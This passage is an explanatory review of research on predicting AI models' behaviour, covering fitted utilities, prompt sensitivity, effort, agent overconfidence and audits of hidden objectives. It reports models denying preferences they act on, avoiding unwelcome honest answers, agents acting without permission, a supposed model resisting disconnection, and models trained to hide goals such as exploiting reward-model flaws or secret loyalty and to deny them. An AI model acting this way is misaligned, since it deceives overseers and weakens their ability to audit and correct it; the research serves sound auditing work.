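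The utilities predicted the preferences of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. Larger models were also more decisive and had fewer cyclic preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle, whereas choosing between each pair by coin toss would produce cycles in a quarter of them.

The larger models also came closer to maximising expected utility. Their utility for a gamble, such as a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, was closer to the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. The same was true when the models had to estimate the probabilities themselves. For example, their utility for a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the average of their utilities for each Democratic candidate winning, weighted by the models' estimates of each candidate's chances.

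Some of the preferences were ones no developer would have chosen. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny favouring any country if someone asks it directly. An observer who relied on that denial would predict its choices wrongly.

They also tested whether the utilities predicted answers to open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. That is far better than chance if there are many paintings, but an observer who always predicted the top option would still often be wrong. The test also didn't measure whether the models would act in line with their answers.

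### Answers that depend on the question

Mazeika and colleagues repeated the exercise with GPT-4o and its smaller version in seven languages, with typing errors, with different labels for the options, and after long stretches of unrelated programming text. The utilities hardly changed. But *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) tested four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o, on whether to sacrifice one person to save several, and found that varying the prompt had effects of 69 to 100 percentage points. One variant only replaced "Yes or No" with "No or Yes".

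These results are compatible because a ranking of 500 outcomes can stay almost the same overall while the answer to one question changes completely. Averaging over both orders of the options also hides some of the instability. If a model always picks the first option, the averaged data make it look indifferent, although an observer who knows the order can predict every answer. A fitted utility function may therefore describe a model's average tendencies well but predict its next answer poorly.

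How closely a model's stated values match its choices also depends on which answers it is allowed to give. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared two rankings of 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, for each of 24 models. One ranking came from abstract questions about the values, and the other from the model's choices in 3,000 written dilemmas. When the models had to pick a side in both parts, the match between the rankings varied widely between models. The match improved when the models could answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract questions and the ranking excluded those answers. For one large Llama model, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones). But when the models could also avoid taking sides in the dilemmas, many did so most of the time, and the correlation fell to around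 zero or below.

Some of these neutral answers may reflect preferential gaps like the one Thornley describes between the egg and the wedding album. Others may be sensible, since whether privacy matters more than truthfulness depends on the case. Either way, the forced choices produced a ranking that often didn't appear when the models could answer neutrally. Agents in real use can usually avoid choosing too, for example by asking for instructions or declining the task.

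A single ranking may also fail to describe a model's preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that several rankings predict open-weight models' choices better than one does, using four sets of items that include jokes and moral dilemmas. If a model switches between rankings, its average preferences can be cyclic even though each ranking is consistent, as with the three-person company board. To predict the model's next choice, an observer would then need to know which ranking it will use.

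### From choosing to doing

A model might choose consistently between hypothetical outcomes without working any harder for the ones it chooses. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested for this in seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini. They first fitted utilities to the models' choices about saving people of different religions or nationalities, saving different animals, and adopting different policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting.

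They then asked each model to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other models judged the two texts without knowing which version had produced each. Zhou and Ackerman made the same kind of comparison for other changes to the prompt.

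| Change to the prompt | How often the text written with the change won |
|---|---|
| A high-ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| An added appeal to try hard | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" instead of "a skilled essayist" | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause instead of no cause | 40.5% |

The models' preferences made no detectable difference to the quality of their work. The judges could detect differences in quality, since an appeal for effort produced better texts in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task.

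An expected-utility maximiser could also do equally good work for outcomes it ranks high and low, if effort mattered little to it, but this explanation doesn't fit the other results well. Suppose that trying harder raises the agent's chance of winning by 0.2, and that it assigns a utility of 10 to the high-ranked outcome and 5 to the low-ranked one. Trying harder then adds 2 to its expected utility in the first case and 1 in the second. If the effort itself lowers its utility by 1.5, the agent tries hard only for the outcome it prefers. If the effort lowers its utility by only 0.5, it tries hard for both, and the judges see no difference. But a model already doing its best for any good cause would have no room to improve when someone appealed to it to try hard. The models did improve, even though funding for a children's hospital was at stake both with and without the appeal.

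Preferences predict some behaviour. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that models' donation advice and refusals matched their preferences, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when a task led to a donation, how long models persisted depended on who would receive it. Preferences may predict these behaviours better than task performance because giving advice, refusing and giving up are choices between options, like the choices used to measure preferences, whereas writing a better essay is not.

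A questionnaire can also lead us to expect a model to act more generously than it does. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared preferences measured by standard questionnaires with those inferred from how the same models played strategic games. The models put more weight on their partner's payoff and on the environment in the questionnaires than in the games.

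### Making models do what they choose

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, models chose between processing a set number of items and processing twice as many. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. For the same length of output, models usually chose the smaller number of items more often when the task was tedious, and this difference was larger in more capable models.

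In another experiment, each model chose which of two questions to answer. The models avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Nearly all of them preferred a set of questions designed to produce the kind of text that models write when free to write anything. Models would typically choose the most popular type of question over the least popular in 97% of direct comparisons. As in Mazeika and colleagues' work, more capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles.

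These are small acts, and an observer could predict many of them from earlier choices. The models also had similar preferences for types of question, with a median rank correlation of about 0.79 across pairs of models, so someone could make a reasonable forecast for an untested model from the tested ones. Their preferences for tasks from different industries were less similar, with correlations mostly between 0.5 and 0.6 and close to zero for several pairs.

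Knowing what the developers wanted would have helped less with prediction. Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives don't easily explain many of these preferences. Developers often reward models for doing tedious tasks, yet the models avoid them. This is a problem for Bostrom's first route to prediction, which infers an agent's goals from what its designers intended.

### Separating beliefs from costs

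Choices between guaranteed outcomes reveal nothing about credences. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied decisions that depend on both credences and utilities. They gave four models descriptions of patients and asked each model for the probability that the patient had a particular condition. Separately, they asked each model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. They then worked out which penalties for a false alarm, a missed case and a deferral best explained the decisions.

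Suppose a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, a missed case as a loss of 4 and deferring as a loss of 0.5. If the probability of illness is *p*, diagnosing it has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, and ruling it out has an expected loss of 4*p*. A model that minimises expected loss will rule out the illness when *p* is below 0.125, diagnose it when *p* is above 0.5, and defer in between. This is the expected-utility formula with losses instead of utilities.

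The table shows how often each model's decision matched the one that minimised expected cost, given the probabilities it had stated. The costs came either from the model's own description or from its decisions. In the last column, the prompt for each decision also included the true probability of illness.

| Model | Costs the model described for the task | Costs inferred from decisions | Costs inferred, true probability supplied |
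|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 90% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 91% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 73% | 99% |

Watching these models' decisions was a better way to predict their behaviour than asking what they cared about. But part of the match between predicted and actual decisions was easy to achieve, because the models deferred almost every time in some settings. A small enough penalty for deferring would explain this regardless of what the models believed.

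A harder test is whether beliefs and costs can be changed separately. Yamin and colleagues predicted how much better the models would do if they received the true probabilities and kept the same costs. The correlation between predicted and actual improvement was −0.26, so models predicted to improve more tended to improve slightly less. Supplying a probability also changed the costs that the models' decisions implied, and made them less willing to defer. Predictions were more accurate when the models were told which costs to use, with a correlation of 0.56.

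So a utility function that fits a model's decisions may stop fitting when the model gets new information, even if that information is only a probability. New evidence changes an ideal expected-utility maximiser's credences but not its utilities. An observer who assumed the same of these models would have wrongly predicted the effect of better information.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A model that fails to do what people want may be reliably pursuing something else, or its behaviour may just vary from one attempt to the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' error is of each kind. They used a standard formula from statistics:

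error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. One model answers 13 every time, so its squared error is always 9, and all of it is bias. Another answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half. Its squared error is also always 9, but its average answer is correct, so all of the error is variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

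The experiments covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, using science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks, and questions about AI safety. Most experiments ran each model at least 30 times on every question. The more reasoning a question called for, or the more actions a programming task took, the larger the share of the error that came from variance. That share was also larger in longer attempts than in shorter attempts at the same question, although the two were about equally accurate, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't seem to be the whole explanation.

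Larger models were not always more consistent. In the Qwen3 family, incoherence fell with size on easy questions but stayed the same or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, bias fell faster than variance. They seemed to learn the goal faster than how to pursue it steadily over many steps.

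Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. One reason to doubt this is that they measure incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance, which can rise while the model becomes more reliable. For example, if bias² falls from 9 to 1 and variance falls from 9 to 4, incoherence rises from 50% to 80%, but the total error falls from 18 to 5.

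Most of the tasks also had known correct answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe the training objectives for them were close to what people intended. They acknowledge that if a training objective is badly specified, bias from that source could dominate as models improve. An agent like the one that ran past the coin in CoinRun would then fail in the same way every time. Since a wrong training objective is one of the main reasons people expect AI to pursue wrong goals, the results provide little evidence about the case that most worries those people.

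Variable behaviour can also serve a constant goal. On open-ended safety questions, Hägele and colleagues measured how much the text of the answers varied. A model that always resisted being disconnected but gave a different reason each time could score as highly variable, even though an observer could predict that it would resist.

Random failures and failures caused by a wrong goal call for different forecasts. If an agent fails randomly and independently in 1% of cases, 1,000 uses will produce about ten failures. Running it three times and taking the majority result reduces the failure rate to about 0.03%, because at least two runs must fail. But if a wrong goal makes the agent fail in 1% of situations, all three runs fail together in those situations, and the rate stays at 1%. The rate could also rise, to as much as 100%, if those situations become common.

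An observer can use past attempts to predict how often an inconsistent agent will fail, as long as conditions stay the same, but can't predict which attempts will fail. If an agent consistently pursues the wrong goal, an observer who discovers that goal may be able to predict the result even in new conditions, while one who hasn't discovered it may be misled by a good record. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several of o4-mini's answers reduced variance as expected and left bias unchanged. They point out that averaging is often impractical for an agent in the real world, which can't undo an action and try again.

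### Agents that predict their own success

One possible way to get a forecast is to ask the agent. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent, running on the same model, then examined each finished piece of code and estimated the probability that it worked.

| Model | Average estimate after the attempt | Actual success rate |
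|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found the same tendency in agents running on GPT-5.1, whose stated confidence exceeded their success rate on all five sets of tasks.

If an agent is always overconfident by about the same amount, an observer can correct for it. Kaddour and colleagues found that a simple statistical adjustment made GPT-5.2 Codex's estimates accurate on average. A bigger problem is that the estimates barely distinguished successes from failures. When one successful and one failed attempt were compared at random, the successful one had the higher estimate only 51% to 58% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. No adjustment that keeps the estimates in the same order can improve this.

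Asking before the attempt seemed to work slightly better, with figures of 53% to 64%, although the agent had less information then. Seeing plausible code may have made the agent more confident. Telling it to look for bugs lowered its estimates by up to 15 percentage points. But the differences in how well the methods separated successes from failures were too small to be sure of with 100 tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 went against the general pattern three quarters of the way through its tasks, when its average estimate of 17% was below its actual success rate.

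Newer models solve many more programming tasks, so the gap between their estimated and actual success rates may have shrunk. A smaller gap wouldn't by itself show that they are better at predicting which attempts will fail. If a model always estimates a 77% chance of success and its success rate rises from 22% to 77%, the gap closes even though its estimates still don't distinguish successes from failures.

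Overconfidence affects an agent's actions as well as its reports. An overconfident agent that acts on the probability it reports may submit code that doesn't work when asking for help would have been better, just as the overconfident agent in the approval example sometimes acted without permission.

### Looking inside

Developers can also examine a model's internal activity, but it consists of unlabelled numbers. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, which estimate an outcome's utility from a weighted sum of the model's internal activity as it reads a description of that outcome. In larger models, the probes predicted the model's choices almost as well as utilities fitted to those choices. This is evidence that the models represent something like a utility internally, and don't just produce answers that happen to fit one.

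But Mazeika and colleagues trained the probes on the model's answers, so the probes have the same limits as those answers. If a preference between two outcomes doesn't affect how well a model writes, as Zhou and Ackerman found, detecting that preference inside the model won't predict how well it writes either. A probe would be more useful if it could reveal a preference that the model conceals, or predict behaviour that the model's answers don't.

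Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives observers another way to look for their goals. But in December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute reported results in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that make this reasoning a less reliable guide than before.

Researchers have built models with hidden goals to test whether inspection can uncover those goals. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model the objective of exploiting flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents describing these flaws, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also came to exploit other flaws that appeared only in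 the documents.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had access to its internals and training data, which outside observers usually lack, and all three found the objective. The fourth team, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not find it. This shows that access helps, but not that inspecting the internals made the difference, because the successful teams could also search the training data.

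Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, extended this to 56 models. They trained each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a particular country, and to deny it when asked directly. They built an AI agent to investigate the models with various tools. The most effective tools used other models to write many different prompts for the model being investigated. So even when auditors can look inside a model, they may learn more by questioning it in varied ways.

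The agent's success also depended on how the models were trained. Models trained on documents were easier to audit than those trained on examples of the behaviour, and further training against confessing made them harder to audit. This makes it hard to say how well an audit would work on a model that acquired a hidden goal by accident, since nobody would know which of these cases it resembled.

An audit that finds nothing is more reassuring when such audits detect a larger share of hidden goals. Suppose the chance of a hidden goal was 10% before the audit. Finding nothing lowers it to about 3% if such audits find 70% of hidden goals, but only to about 8% if they find 20%.

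Even after a successful audit, a model's actions may be hard to predict. If an observer discovers that a model defers too readily to its users, they can predict fairly directly that it will agree with a user's mistaken claim. But if they discover that it is secretly loyal to a particular country, they also have to know which policy it believes would help that country before they can predict what it would advise in a trade dispute.
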